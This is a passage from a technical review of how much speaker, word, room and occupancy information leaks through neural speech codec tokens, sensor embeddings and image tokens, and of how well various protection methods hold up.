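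Ju and colleagues tested the split by replacing a recording's voice vector with another person's. Similarity to the new speaker was 0.86, and the WER was 3.5%, compared with 3.3% for the original recordings. The labels and penalties were not enough without the bottleneck, as similarity fell to 0.73 and the result sounded like a mixture of the two voices.

The speaker penalty can also miss speaker information in individual streams, because it applies only to the sum of the content, prosody and detail vectors. Suppose the content vector contributes 1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and the detail vector contributes the reverse. The sum is 0 for both, so the speaker classifier can't distinguish them, but anyone who receives only the content tokens can. Replacing the voice vector would not reveal this leak, because the other three vectors are still added together and the speaker differences still cancel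 out.

### Clustering the words and splitting the remainder

Aihara, Masuyama and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations*, need no labels. They replace each WavLM vector w_t with the nearest of 1,000 fixed cluster centres, c_t, which serves as the content token. They then split the remainder into a part that stays constant and a part that changes:

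$$r_t=w_t-c_t,\qquad p_t=\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the remainder over the utterance become the speaker code. The changing part, p_t, passes through an eight-number bottleneck and becomes the prosody code.

In the earlier clustering example, "ee" gave 0 for Anna and 2 for Ben, "ah" gave 10 and 12, and the two centres were at 1 and 11. Anna's remainder is always −1 and Ben's is always 1, so the mean remainder identifies the speaker and the content token identifies only the vowel. With four centres, at 0, 2, 10 and 12, every remainder is zero and each content token identifies both the vowel and the speaker. The method therefore depends on having few enough centres, and 1,000 may be too many. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* found that most speakers could be identified from HuBERT tokens with that many centres. Aihara and colleagues showed in plots that their speaker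 codes grouped by speaker and their prosody codes did not, but they did not plot the content codes.

The content stream runs at 500 bit/s and the prosody stream at 1,000 bit/s, while the speaker code takes 1,280 bits for the whole utterance. To test how the size of the speaker code matters, recordings were given another person's code, and a verification model was used to check whether the new voice was recognisable. The equal error rate (EER), where lower means a better imitation, was 12.1% with 160 bits, 9.7% with 640 and 5.6% with 1,280, but rose to 7.5% with 2,560.

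Rebuilding a voice well took more than a thousand bits, far more than it takes to identify the speaker. Withholding the speaker code therefore makes someone harder to imitate, but the content tokens could still contain the much smaller amount of information needed to identify them.

### Speech recognition and missing audio

In *DSA-Tokenizer*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) train the two streams one after the other. For the content stream, they add a quantizer to HuBERT and train both to transcribe about 4,000 hours of Chinese and English speech. The quantizer rounds each of six numbers to one of four levels, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible tokens. At 25 tokens per second, the stream runs at 300 bit/s. Transcription training does not directly reward keeping information about the voice, and Srivastava and colleagues had already found that training an encoder to transcribe removes much of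 that information.

Zhang and colleagues then freeze the content tokenizer and train a 400 bit/s acoustic tokenizer together with a decoder. An extra loss trains the acoustic tokens to match a speaker embedding of the recording. If the decoder only had to rebuild whole recordings, the acoustic tokens could also carry the words, so the system hides the spectrogram after a random point in about half of the training examples. The decoder then reconstructs the hidden part from all the content tokens but only the acoustic tokens from before that point. These earlier acoustic tokens can carry information about the speaker's voice, but not about which words come next.

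This exercise, called inpainting, hardly affected ordinary reconstruction, where the WER was 2.2% with it and 2.3% without it. But when the content came from one recording and the voice from another, removing inpainting raised the WER from 2.6% to 134.9%. The decoder therefore needed inpainting to combine streams from different recordings. Inpainting cannot have removed speaker information from the content tokens, because the content tokenizer was already frozen.

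### Probes and swapped streams

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests on their tokenizer and several others. First, for each stream, they trained one small network to identify 1,251 celebrities in VoxCeleb1 and another to transcribe LibriSpeech. Then they tested voice cloning by combining the content tokens of one recording with the acoustic tokens of another, and measured the WER and the similarity to the second speaker. SAC is another codec with separate content and acoustic branches. For the codecs with a single RVQ stack, "content" means the first codebook and "acoustic" the next seven.

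| Tokenizer | Speaker named, content | WER, content | Speaker named, acoustic | WER, acoustic | Similarity after swap | WER after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 16.28% | 64.9% | 17.68% | 69.7% | 0.09 | 98.3% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 12.08% | 17.8% | 25.80% | 21.9% | 0.13 | 13.0% |
| FACodec | 7.13% | 13.5% | 22.95% | 100.1% | 0.26 | 5.8% |
| SAC | 6.57% | 9.3% | 21.82% | 106.2% | 0.13 | 90.2% |
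| DSA-Tokenizer | 2.35% | 6.28% | 23.65% | 120.4% | 0.61 | 2.5% |

DSA-Tokenizer separated the streams best. Its content tokens gave the most accurate transcripts and the lowest speaker identification accuracy, 2.35%, about a tenth of that from its acoustic tokens. This is still 29 times the chance rate of 0.08%. Some of this accuracy may come from the words and their timing. Mehlman and colleagues identified speakers with 3.3% accuracy from these alone, among the same number of celebrities.

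The probe was also fairly weak. It identified the speaker in only about 17% of recordings from EnCodec tokens, although the low EERs in *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens* suggest that these tokens contain much more information about the speaker. A stronger network might also detect more of this information in DSA-Tokenizer's content tokens.

Recognisers can output words that weren't spoken, which can push the word error rate (WER) above 100%. The acoustic tokens' WER of 120% therefore doesn't show that they hide the words better than FACodec's tokens, which gave 100%. Another recogniser might also be able to recover the words.

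Combining the content tokens from one recording with the acoustic tokens from another can show whether either stream carries information meant for the other. If the output still sounds like the first speaker, the content tokens contain that person's voice, and if it includes words from the second recording, the acoustic tokens contain words. Mimi's acoustic tokens may contain words. After a swap, its output was fairly similar to the second speaker (0.53), but the word error rate was 107.5%. Ballier and colleagues found that Mimi's content codebook predicts phones less accurately than all eight codebooks together, which suggests that the acoustic codebooks hold some of the words.

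But a swap can fail for other reasons. The speaker could be identified from SAC's content tokens about half as often as from SpeechTokenizer's. Yet after a swap, SAC's speech was almost unintelligible, while SpeechTokenizer's had a word error rate of 13%. The SAC decoder may not have learned to combine streams from different recordings. SpeechTokenizer and EnCodec were also at a disadvantage because the test used only two codebooks from each. Even without a swap, two SpeechTokenizer codebooks gave a similarity of only 0.36.

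A successful voice swap doesn't prove that the content tokens are anonymous. A decoder that has learned to take the voice from the acoustic tokens may ignore any voice information in the content tokens, but an attacker can train a network to use it. The similarity score compares the converted speech only with the new speaker. A privacy test should also compare it with the original speaker and check whether a classifier trained on the content tokens can identify who spoke.

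### How the Universal Speech Codec hides the speaker

Tura-Vecino and colleagues wanted content tokens that also keep a speaker's expression, so language models trained on them can produce natural speech. The first codebook of their Universal Speech Codec is meant to hold the words, pace, emphasis and mood. The other five codebooks hold whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the voice.

They used gradient reversal to train the encoder against a speaker classifier, a four-layer transformer that takes the first codebook as input. They trained the classifier on labelled studio recordings of more than 1,000 speakers, which made up a fifth of each training batch. Gradient reversal alone badly damaged the content, so they also distilled the ninth layer of a multilingual HuBERT model into the first codebook, as in SpeechTokenizer.

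The reconstruction losses caused another difficulty because they reward preserving the speaker's voice as well as expression. For about half of the training, the decoder received fewer codebooks. When it received only the first, the reconstruction losses updated the decoder and quantizer but not the encoder. The decoder could therefore learn to produce expressive speech from the first codebook without the losses training the encoder to put more of the speaker's voice into it.

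With its published weights, the total loss is

$$L=15L_{\text{spec}}+L_{\text{GAN}}+2L_{\text{feat}}+L_{\text{code}}+0.25L_{\text{commit}}+45L_{\text{distill}}+25L_{\text{spk}}$$

L_spec compares spectrograms. L_GAN and L_feat come from networks trained to distinguish rebuilt speech from real speech, and are lower when the output resembles the real recordings. L_code and L_commit keep the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries close together. L_distill measures the distance from HuBERT, and L_spk is the speaker classifier's loss, whose gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder.

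A penalty based on a limited set of speakers may not protect anyone else, so Tura-Vecino and colleagues also added Laplace noise with ε = 15. Before quantization, the codec reduces each vector from 768 numbers to eight. They clipped these so that their absolute values added up to at most C, and gave the noise a scale of 2C/15. The average total size of the noise is then

$$8\times\frac{2C}{15}\approx1.07\,C$$

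The noise is therefore slightly larger, on average, than the largest vector the clipping allows. To remain useful, the tokens had to depend on differences large enough to remain detectable despite the noise. This requirement may have removed finer differences between voices.

They trained the codec for a million steps on three-second clips from more than 100,000 hours of speech. They then froze the encoder and codebooks and trained a new decoder for higher-quality sound. The finished codec runs without the noise, so its tokens have no differential privacy guarantee. Keeping the noise would not have given a useful guarantee, because the privacy budgets of the 150 tokens in a six-second recording would add up to 2,250.

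### Ranking 7,974 speakers

To measure what remained of the voice, Tura-Vecino and colleagues decoded speech from the first codebook and used TitaNet, an existing speaker-recognition model, to compare voices. They had 7,974 speakers, each with 45 utterances in a reference set and 45 in a test set, averaging six seconds. In each trial, they took one test utterance and compared it with one random reference utterance from every speaker. They ranked all the speakers by similarity and recorded the position r of the true one. After 100 trials, they calculated each speaker's mean rank:

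$$\bar r_s=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{l=1}^{100}r_s^{(l)}$$

A perfect attacker would have a mean rank of 1, and one guessing at random would average 3,988. The "linkability" test compares protected recordings with each other to see whether an attacker can link two from the same person. The "singling out" test compares original recordings with protected ones. The table gives the median speaker's mean rank and, in the "lowest 1%" columns, the value below which the most recognisable 1% of speakers fall.

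For FACodec, the test used the content and prosody tokens with an average voice vector. The last two columns show how well the decoded speech of ten other speakers kept the original sentiment and pitch contour. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Speech | Linkability, median | Linkability, lowest 1% | Singling out, median | Singling out, lowest 1% | Sentiment | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
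| DAC | 267 | 12 | 182 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| EnCodec | 436 | 37 | 674 | 32 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| FACodec | 465 | 42 | 415 | 14 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Universal Speech Codec, no noise in training | 495 | 35 | 321 | 12 | – | – |
| Universal Speech Codec | 1,029 | 160 | 816 | 69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1,930 | 775 | 2,460 | 602 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Guessing | 3,988 | 3,452 | 3,988 | 3,452 | – | – |

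Training the Universal Speech Codec with noise doubled its median linkability rank and raised the lowest 1% from 35 to 160. Without the noise, it did little better than EnCodec on linkability and worse on singling out, although EnCodec isn't designed to hide the speaker. The speaker penalty may still have helped, because speech from EnCodec's first codebook is badly degraded, with a WER of 22.6% compared with 9.1% for the Universal Speech Codec, and this may have made speakers harder for TitaNet to recognize.

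In a listening test, people heard speech decoded from the first codebook and chose which of two speakers it came from. They were right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With the original recordings they were right only 61% of the time, so the task was hard even without any protection.

One reason is that Tura-Vecino and colleagues took the test's wrong answer options from speakers whom TitaNet had ranked closer to the decoded speech than the true speaker was, so a listener who relied on the same cues as TitaNet would tend to choose the wrong person. The test covered only 20 speakers, too few to estimate how often listeners would recognise people in general.

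### Why a high mean rank does not guarantee anonymity

Tura-Vecino and colleagues call the lowest-1% rank the "k-anonymity factor". In the strict sense, a dataset is k-anonymous if each person's record is indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. A mean rank of 160 does not establish this. Suppose the true speaker ranks first in 90 trials and 1,591st in the other ten:

$$\frac{90\times1+10\times1591}{100}=160$$

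An attacker who always chose the top match would be right 90% of the time. Even the median of 1,029 could come from a speaker who ranks first in 74% of trials and at random in the rest. The real ranks may well be more evenly spread, but the mean doesn't show this. The share of trials in which the true speaker ranked first or in the top ten would be a better measure of the risk.

A speaker can rank below other people as a match for their own protected recording and still be distinguishable from them. The recording might resemble 159 other speakers more than its actual speaker, but in a way that is consistent across recordings and that an attacker could learn. Each trial also used only one utterance per person, while an attacker with all 45 utterances could combine the evidence.

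TitaNet used none of these possibilities, which makes it an ignorant attacker. It was trained on ordinary speech, whereas the protected speech has an unnatural pitch and seems to change speaker within a sentence. Its failure may be partly due to this mismatch.

Results for SpeechTokenizer show how much the choice of attacker can matter. Its first codebook gave the best ranks in this test, but a network that Zhang and colleagues trained directly on those tokens identified the speaker in 12.08% of VoxCeleb1 recordings, about 150 times the chance rate. The datasets differ, and in VoxCeleb1 the attacker had training examples from every speaker. Still, the ranking test alone isn't enough to conclude, as Tura-Vecino and colleagues do, that linking recordings is infeasible for state-of-the-art speaker recognition.

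### Expression and identity

Tura-Vecino and colleagues argue that content tokens that keep more expression are more likely to reveal the speaker, because the way someone speaks is part of their identity. The three codecs designed to separate content from voice follow this pattern. SpeechTokenizer had the best linkability ranks, but its first codebook produced flat, robotic speech. FACodec preserved the most pitch and sentiment but had a median rank of only 465. The Universal Speech Codec fell between them on all three measures.

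However, some codecs lose expression without gaining privacy. EnCodec and DAC had worse linkability ranks than the Universal Speech Codec and also preserved less sentiment. Better training can therefore improve both expression and privacy, at least against this attacker.

How much vocal expression the tokens should keep depends on what they are used for. A transcription service needs almost none, so its developers can choose tokens that discard pitch and emotion. A voice assistant that responds to a caller's mood needs some, but the rise in pitch that signals annoyance may also help to identify the caller.

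### Sending only the content tokens

Sending only the content tokens reduces the bit rate from 1,600 to 350 bit/s for the Universal Speech Codec, and from 700 to 300 bit/s for DSA-Tokenizer. More importantly, the receiver no longer gets the detailed description needed to copy the voice, so an attacker who intercepts the stream will find it harder to identify the speaker and much harder to imitate them.

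The receiver can still produce natural speech by supplying another voice. Tura-Vecino and colleagues trained a text-to-speech model to predict all six codebooks, then gave it the first codebook from one speaker and a voice sample from another. The model filled in the other five codebooks to match the sample, without needing a transcript. In informal listening tests, the result kept the first speaker's words and expression. A company could use this approach to give every caller a standard voice.

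The content tokens are designed to preserve the spoken words, so they don't hide what was said. Anyone who obtains DSA-Tokenizer's content stream can train a small recogniser that transcribes it, getting about 6% of the words wrong. Names, addresses and medical details therefore need separate protection, such as encryption or removal before transmission.

Franzreb and colleagues found that the words and timing can also identify the speaker, even if no trace of the voice remains. Adding formal protection to the speaker embedding does not solve this problem, because Ngong and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the content stream does not reveal the speaker. None of the content streams that Zhang and colleagues tested meets this condition.

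## Words, speakers and surroundings in sensor features

Content tokens are designed to preserve the spoken words, so an attacker who obtains the tokens can try to recover those words. The attacker can decode the tokens into audio and run an ordinary speech recogniser on it, or train a recogniser on the tokens themselves. *BiSAT* (2026), which introduces a tokenizer of the same name, reports results from both tests for several tokenizers. The table gives word error rates (WERs) on English recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences volunteers recorded on their own devices. The last column shows how often a network trained on the tokens identified the speaker in VoxCeleb1.

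| Tokenizer | Bits per second | WER, decoded audio | WER, recogniser trained on tokens | Speaker named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiSAT | 375 | 16.5% | 37.7% | 40.4% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 317 | 17.5% | 74.2% | 24.7% |
| X-Codec2 | 800 | 19.1% | 89.7% | 5.6% |
| FocalCodec | 325 | 25.5% | 86.7% | 31.3% |
| WavTokenizer | 480 | 47.0% | 110.5% | 10.1% |
| Original recordings | – | 11.0% | – | – |

Decoding the tokens to audio and transcribing it with Whisper gave much better transcripts for every tokenizer than using a recogniser trained on the tokens themselves. The token recogniser was trained on only 100 hours of audiobooks, while Whisper was trained on a far larger and more varied collection. Someone who tried only the token recogniser on X-Codec2 would wrongly conclude that its tokens hide most of the words.

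BiSAT's tokens gave the best transcripts and also revealed the most about the speaker. During training, one encoder learns to rebuild the spectrogram and another learns to predict the transcript. The tokenizer has a codebook for each, and picks the single index k whose two entries together lie closest to the encoders' outputs, a_t and s_t:

$$z_t=\arg\min_k\left(\lVert a_t-c^{(a)}_k\rVert^2+\lVert s_t-c^{(s)}_k\rVert^2\right)$$

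Each token therefore depends on the sound of the voice as well as the words. Training a tokenizer to transcribe speech doesn't remove information about the voice if another part of the training rewards keeping it.

### Masking chosen words

A sender may want to hide only a name or a card number and leave the rest of the sentence understandable. Williams, Fong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Disentanglement with Multilingual and Monolingual VQ-VAE*, did this by editing tokens. One encoder in their model turns speech into a sequence of phone codes, and another produces a single speaker code for the whole recording, so changing some of the phone codes should hide words without changing the voice.

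They aligned each recording with its transcript to find where the phrase began and ended, overwrote the phone codes in that stretch, and decoded the result. One mask used codes taken from speech-like noise. The other reversed the original codes, so that 12, 40, 40, 7 became 7, 40, 40, 12. Listeners can't understand the reversed phrase, but anyone who suspects the reversal can undo it. The noise codes contain nothing of the original phrase, although they still reveal its position and length.

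The test used only 16 examples, made from two sentences and two speakers. Listeners judged the voice consistent throughout the sentence 70 to 76% of the time with the noise mask and 64 to 78% with reversal. A commercial recogniser had a WER of 24% on the natural recordings, 53 to 61% with the noise mask and 47 to 68% with reversal. Masking is meant to cause some of this increase, but the decoder may also have damaged the unmasked words. A WER for unmasked speech from the same decoder would have separated the two effects, but Williams and colleagues did not report one.

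An ordinary WER can't tell a hidden card number from a garbled greeting. Williams, Yamagishi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Speech Content Privacy*, proposed a mask error rate that counts the two kinds of mistake separately:

$$\mathrm{MER}=\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{FN}+\beta\,\mathrm{FP}}{\text{words in the utterance}}$$

FN is the number of sensitive words left audible, FP is the number of harmless words masked by mistake, and α and β set the penalty for each. Suppose someone says "my account number is four two seven one", and the system masks "is", "four", "two" and "seven" but misses "one". With α = 5 and β = 1, the rate is (5 + 1)/8 = 0.75. Masking all four digits and "is" would lower the rate to 0.125.

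*Revisiting Speech Content Privacy* also compares adding noise to a phrase and replacing the phrase with noise. After an attempt to remove the noise from both versions, the phrase with added noise was more intelligible because it still contained the original speech. The paper suggests that a reversible mask may suit a phone call, where the receiver should recover the words, but not a dataset for third parties.

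In every case, the device has to find the sensitive words before it can mask them. Williams, Fong and colleagues chose the phrases by hand and located them using transcripts. A deployed system would need a recogniser or a keyword detector, and any word it misses stays in the stream.

### Estimating leakage while a device is running

A filter may hide the words in one clip but not in another. Kirigami, for example, detects speech in a recording and removes it while keeping other sounds. At one fixed setting, a recogniser got from 45% to 100% of the phones wrong, depending on the clip. *CLEAR* presents a way to estimate this error rate from the filtered audio alone, so that a device could strengthen the filter when too much speech gets through.

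The method runs N different recognisers on the filtered audio and measures how much their transcripts disagree:

$$c=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1-s_{ij})$$

Here s_ij is the similarity between the transcripts from recognisers i and j, where 1 means identical. If three recognisers produce transcripts with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the disagreements are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the score is their average, 0.27. A low score suggests that words are still recognisable. If either recogniser in a pair returns nothing, the pair counts as complete disagreement.

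The researchers filtered 100 clips of about two seconds at 13 Kirigami settings. They compared the scores with the phone error rate of a HuBERT-based recogniser kept out of the group. The rank correlation was 0.80 over the 1,300 filtered clips and 0.98 between the averages for the 13 settings, so the method is better at comparing settings than at judging one clip. Phone error rates predicted from the scores were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for always predicting the mean.

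The method also warns the user about particular words when at least two recognisers output them. In 30 clips containing 74 words, it flagged 42 words with the weakest of three filter settings, 32 of them correctly. With the strongest setting, it flagged 17, eight of them correctly.

Three recognisers were enough for a correlation of 0.81. They took 0.3 seconds to process a clip on a server graphics card, which a small room sensor does not have.

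Neither these recognisers nor the one used as the attacker had been trained on filtered speech. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about what an informed attacker, who could train on Kirigami's output, would recover. The tests also used filtered audio rather than tokens or embeddings. To check an embedding this way, a device would need a decoder, and a poor decoder would itself make the recognisers disagree.

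### An office sensor that sends 32 numbers a second

A sensor can discard all spoken words if its task doesn't require them. Chae and Son designed their office sensor to help control lighting and ventilation. Ordinary motion sensors often register an occupied room as empty when people sit still. Theirs detects typing, coughs, turning pages and other sounds that people make while working.

Chae and Son trained the encoder on ten-second scenes assembled from recordings of empty rooms, isolated office sounds and read speech. They added echoes measured in the same rooms. The encoder learned to produce embeddings from which a second network could recognise 16 kinds of sound, 13 of them made by people. Speech is only one of the 16, so the training did not require the encoder to preserve what anyone said.

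Chae and Son tested three attacks on the embeddings, with recordings of LibriSpeech readers who were not in the encoder's training data:

- To recover words, they trained a decoder on 2,703 utterances to rebuild the speech, then transcribed the result with Whisper.
- To identify the speaker, they trained a recurrent network, which reads the embeddings in order and combines evidence from the whole utterance. It had to choose among 40 people and had training examples from each.
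- To infer the speaker's sex, they trained the same kind of network on 40 other people, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising individuals.

The learned embedding was compared with three simpler representations. Log-mel frames record the energy in 64 frequency bands 100 times a second. Log-mel statistics keep only the mean and standard deviation of each band over each second. The loudness envelope tracks the overall strength of the sound without separating frequencies.

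| What the device sends | Numbers per second | Words recovered | Speaker named | Sex inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel frames | 6,400 | 94.3% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| Log-mel statistics | 128 | 0.8% | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| Loudness envelope | 80 | 0.9% | 22.4% | 55.8% |
| Learned embedding | 32 | 0.9% | 76.8% | 81.9% |
| Guessing | – | – | 2.5% | 53.0% |

Practically all the words were recoverable from the log-mel frames, judged against the 94.5% that Whisper recovered from the clean audio. Reducing each second to summary statistics removed nearly all the words but hardly affected speaker identification, because a voice changes much more slowly than the words. Speakers were harder to identify from the learned embedding than from the statistics, but the right person was still identified about 31 times as often as by chance.

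A recovery rate below 1% may be due to chance alone. Nicolaou and Efstratiou measured a chance level of about 2%, though on different audio and with a slightly different measure. An attacker might still do better with more training data, or by trying to detect a few specific words instead of transcribing everything.

### Four ways to hide the speaker from the sensor's server

Chae and Son tried four changes, separately and in combination. Noise-floor normalisation subtracts the background level in each frequency band, which they estimate as the 10th percentile over a ten-second block:

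$$\tilde m_{f,\tau}=m_{f,\tau}-Q_{0.1}(m_f)$$

If a fan keeps one band at 30 dB and a cough raises it to 50 dB, the encoder receives about 0 for the fan and 20 for the cough. This is meant to make the sensor work equally well in different rooms and with different microphones.

The second change was adversarial training with gradient reversal, against a network trained to identify the 251 training speakers. The third reduced the embedding from 32 numbers to eight. In the fourth, the device itself calculated the probability of each of the 16 sounds and sent only those probabilities.

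The last column of the table shows how well each version detected human sounds in 11 recordings from real offices. The score is the probability that a second of audio containing such a sound ranks above a second without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the device sends | Speaker named | Sex inferred | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numbers, no protection | 76.8% | 81.9% | 0.83 |
| 32 numbers, normalised | 68.6% | 75.3% | 0.87 |
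| 32 numbers, normalised, adversary with λ = 1 | 60.3% | 73.2% | 0.86 |
| 32 numbers, normalised, adversary with λ = 3 | 55.3% | 60.1% | 0.87 |
| 8 numbers, normalised | 46.6% | 66.7% | 0.86 |
| 8 numbers, normalised, adversary with λ = 3 | 33.6% | 85.5% | 0.74 |
| 16 probabilities, normalised | 47.1% | 65.4% | 0.87 |
| 16 probabilities, normalised, adversary with λ = 3 | 37.5% | 60.3% | 0.87 |

Normalisation improved detection and made speakers harder to identify. This may be partly because LibriSpeech volunteers record at home, each with their own microphone and background noise. The attacker could have been using these as clues, and normalisation removes much of the steady background.

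Shrinking the embedding to eight numbers protected the speaker's identity more than adversarial training did, and barely reduced detection. Combining the two gave the lowest speaker accuracy, 33.6%, but detection fell to 0.74 and accuracy for sex rose from 66.7% to 85.5%. The adversary had penalised the encoder only for revealing who was speaking. But with 32 numbers, the same adversary lowered accuracy for sex from 75.3% to 60.1%. Chae and Son trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. A developer who wants to hide both identity and sex would have to test for each, and probably train against each.

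Sending the 16 probabilities was the best compromise. It left detection unchanged because the server calculates its score from them. The probabilities can still identify a speaker, perhaps because the network assigns slightly higher probabilities of laughter or throat-clearing to one person's speech than to another's. However, the server cannot learn to recognise a 17th sound unless someone updates the device.

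The server scores each second of audio using only the largest of the 13 probabilities for human sounds, so the device could send just that number. Chae and Son did not test this, but they plan to add quantization and noise to the probabilities.

Chae and Son point out that their speaker test favours the attacker, who has clean speech recorded close to the microphone, a complete list of candidates and labelled recordings of each. In a real office, people would be farther from the microphone and other sounds would overlap with their voices. They still recommend treating the transmitted data as able to identify speakers until someone has tested it under realistic conditions.

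### Speakers and recordings in general-purpose sound embeddings

Many developers use a ready-made sound model instead of training their own encoder. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested four such models, which recognise sounds such as alarms and breaking glass. She took 100 two-second Common Voice clips by five speakers, trained a simple linear classifier on one clip from each speaker, and tested it on other clips. Guessing would identify the correct speaker 20% of the time.

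| Model | Numbers in the embedding | Speaker named | Gender inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 512 | 72% | 100% |
| PANNs | 2,048 | 52% | 83% |
| AST | 768 | 51% | 88% |
| YAMNet | 1,024 | 43% | 73% |

CLAP's embeddings were the smallest but leaked the most information, so size alone doesn't determine the risk. They also had the strongest statistical relationship with ECAPA-TDNN speaker embeddings, while YAMNet's had the weakest.

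These figures come from only five speakers, so they can't show how well an attacker would do in a larger group. The gender test used the same people for training and testing, so a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the five individuals. Common Voice contributors use their own equipment, so the classifier may have recognised a microphone or a room as well as a voice.

An embedding may also retain enough detail to identify the recording it came from. In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) trained an audio generator to rebuild five-second music clips from the embeddings of several models. They removed any singing first, so their results concern instruments rather than speech. They checked how often the rebuilt clip resembled its source more than any other clip in a set of 26,367, which would happen about 0.004% of the time by chance.

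The match was right 0.6% of the time with a single CLAP vector for the whole clip and 2.4% of the time with one vector per second. With another model, ConvNeXt, it was right 9.4% of the time when Glytsos and McFee averaged the features over frequency and 35.2% when they kept the frequency positions separate. The encoder was the same within each pair, so the additional detail in time or frequency caused the improvement. With vectors from EnCodec, a neural codec, the match was right 89.4% of the time using the shared generator and 100% using EnCodec's own decoder.

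A developer can therefore limit reconstruction by averaging over time and frequency before sending anything, but this mainly protects information that changes quickly. The office sensor's averaged features still identified the speaker, and they might also identify a room, since its echo stays constant too.

### Room and microphone

Every room adds its own echo to speech. A common measure of this echo is reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. *Acoustic Teleportation via Disentangled Neural Audio Codec Representations* (Grundhuber, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) presents a codec with one token stream for the speech and another for the room. Swapping the room streams of two recordings makes each person sound as if they were in the other's room. On two-dimensional maps, the room embeddings formed clear groups by room, while the speech embeddings formed only diffuse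 ones.

In *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction*, Grundhuber and Habets (2026) later trained small networks on each stream of this codec. For recordings from rooms the networks had not seen, the reverberation time predicted from the room stream correlated with the true value at about 0.9. With the speech stream, the correlation was still above 0.75, so sending only the speech tokens still reveals a good deal about the room.

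The streams leaked less in the other direction. A network identified which of 100 speakers was talking with 83.1% accuracy from the speech stream and 26.3% from the room stream. Accuracy from the room stream was about 26 times the chance rate, although Grundhuber and Habets describe the speaker's identity as effectively confined to the speech stream.

Grundhuber and Habets trace the difference to the training. The codec has to combine one person's speech stream with another person's room stream and produce the first person's voice. Any trace of the second voice in the room stream makes this harder, so training discourages it. Training doesn't penalise room information in the speech stream, because the decoder can ignore it and use the room stream instead. They suggest adding a gradient-reversal penalty for this information.

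They call their measurements a lower bound, but a correlation of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds because the simulated rooms had either short or long reverberation times, with a gap between them. A network that could only tell the two groups apart would already achieve a fairly high correlation. Many rooms also share the same reverberation time, so knowing it doesn't identify the room.

Other researchers have identified particular rooms and devices from audio rather than tokens. *EnvId* (2024) describes a forensic method that compares a recording with a few samples from each candidate room. Investigators rarely know exactly where the microphone stood, so the test compares recordings from one position in each of 30 simulated rooms with samples from other positions.

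Microphones also leave traces in recordings, which a classifier can learn to recognise and researchers can forge. *MicAugment* (2020) trained a classifier to identify which of 21 phones had made a recording. It then altered clean recordings to imitate a particular phone, using 15 seconds of audio from that phone, and fooled the classifier 68.3% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this information survives tokenization. A codec that rebuilds the waveform faithfully has to keep the echo and background noise along with the voice. The speaker stream may also carry some of this information, since speaker embeddings often encode the recording environment, according to *Learning Disentangled Phone and Speaker Representations in a Semi-Supervised VQ-VAE Paradigm* (2020). Background noise might also affect how often each token occurs, but *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*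 (August 2026) found no earlier systematic study of this.

*Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings* (2023) trained classifiers to recognise musical instruments from the embeddings of three sound models. For some instruments, the classifiers did worse on test recordings from a different dataset. This is some indirect evidence that the embeddings contain information about how each dataset was made as well as which instrument is playing, although the datasets could also differ in the music itself.

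### Routines in a loudness signal

Even a signal that hides the speaker's identity fairly well can reveal when people are at home. Chae and Son identified the speaker less often from the loudness envelope than from any other representation they tested. They also studied envelopes from microphones in six homes, where other researchers had recorded whether anyone was in. Every home was loudest in the ten minutes after someone arrived and in the ten minutes before someone left.

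Chae and Son trained a network to summarise up to 11 hours of these signals and used the summaries to predict whether a home was occupied. For homes not used in training, the predictions ranked an occupied moment above an unoccupied one 75% of the time. Simple loudness statistics did about as well. The predictions are far from perfect, but a burglar with weeks of access to the signal could look for a regular pattern.

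Removing this information would defeat the purpose of the sensor, which is to detect whether someone is present. The building's operator can only limit who receives the signal, how detailed it is and how long anyone keeps it.

### Image tokens and other sensors

Cameras can also send tokens instead of raw data. In *Adaptive Token Merging for Efficient Transformer Semantic Communication at the Edge*, Erak, Alhussein and colleagues (2025) studied a system that divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. They call these vectors tokens, although they don't come from a codebook. The device averages tokens whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so it sends fewer of them for an image with a plain background. In an image-classification test, this reduced the data sent by more than 80% without lowering accuracy.

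Erak and colleagues also tested an attacker who sends public images through the system and trains a network to reconstruct them from the tokens. Merging more tokens made the reconstructions worse. They call these results preliminary, and a poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the person in the picture is anonymous. Merging removes repetition first, so it may blur a plain wall long before it affects a distinctive face. A classifier trained on the tokens might still recognise the person, just as Chae and Son identified speakers using embeddings from which almost no words could be recovered.

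Failure to rebuild speech from motion-sensor or radar features likewise would not show that the wearer is anonymous, because recognising a person by their movements is a different task. A developer would have to test for speech and identity separately, using attack models trained on the features the device sends.

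## How protection holds up against attackers who know the system

An anonymizer usually looks much safer against a ready-made speaker-recognition model than against one trained on the anonymizer's output. Results from the VoicePrivacy contests, run by an international group of researchers since 2020, show how large the difference can be, because successive attackers have tested the same systems on the same recordings. Four of the strongest systems from 2024 had equal error rates (EERs) above 40% at the time, but by March 2026 a newer attacker had reduced them to between 7% and 26%.

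### The contest's protocol

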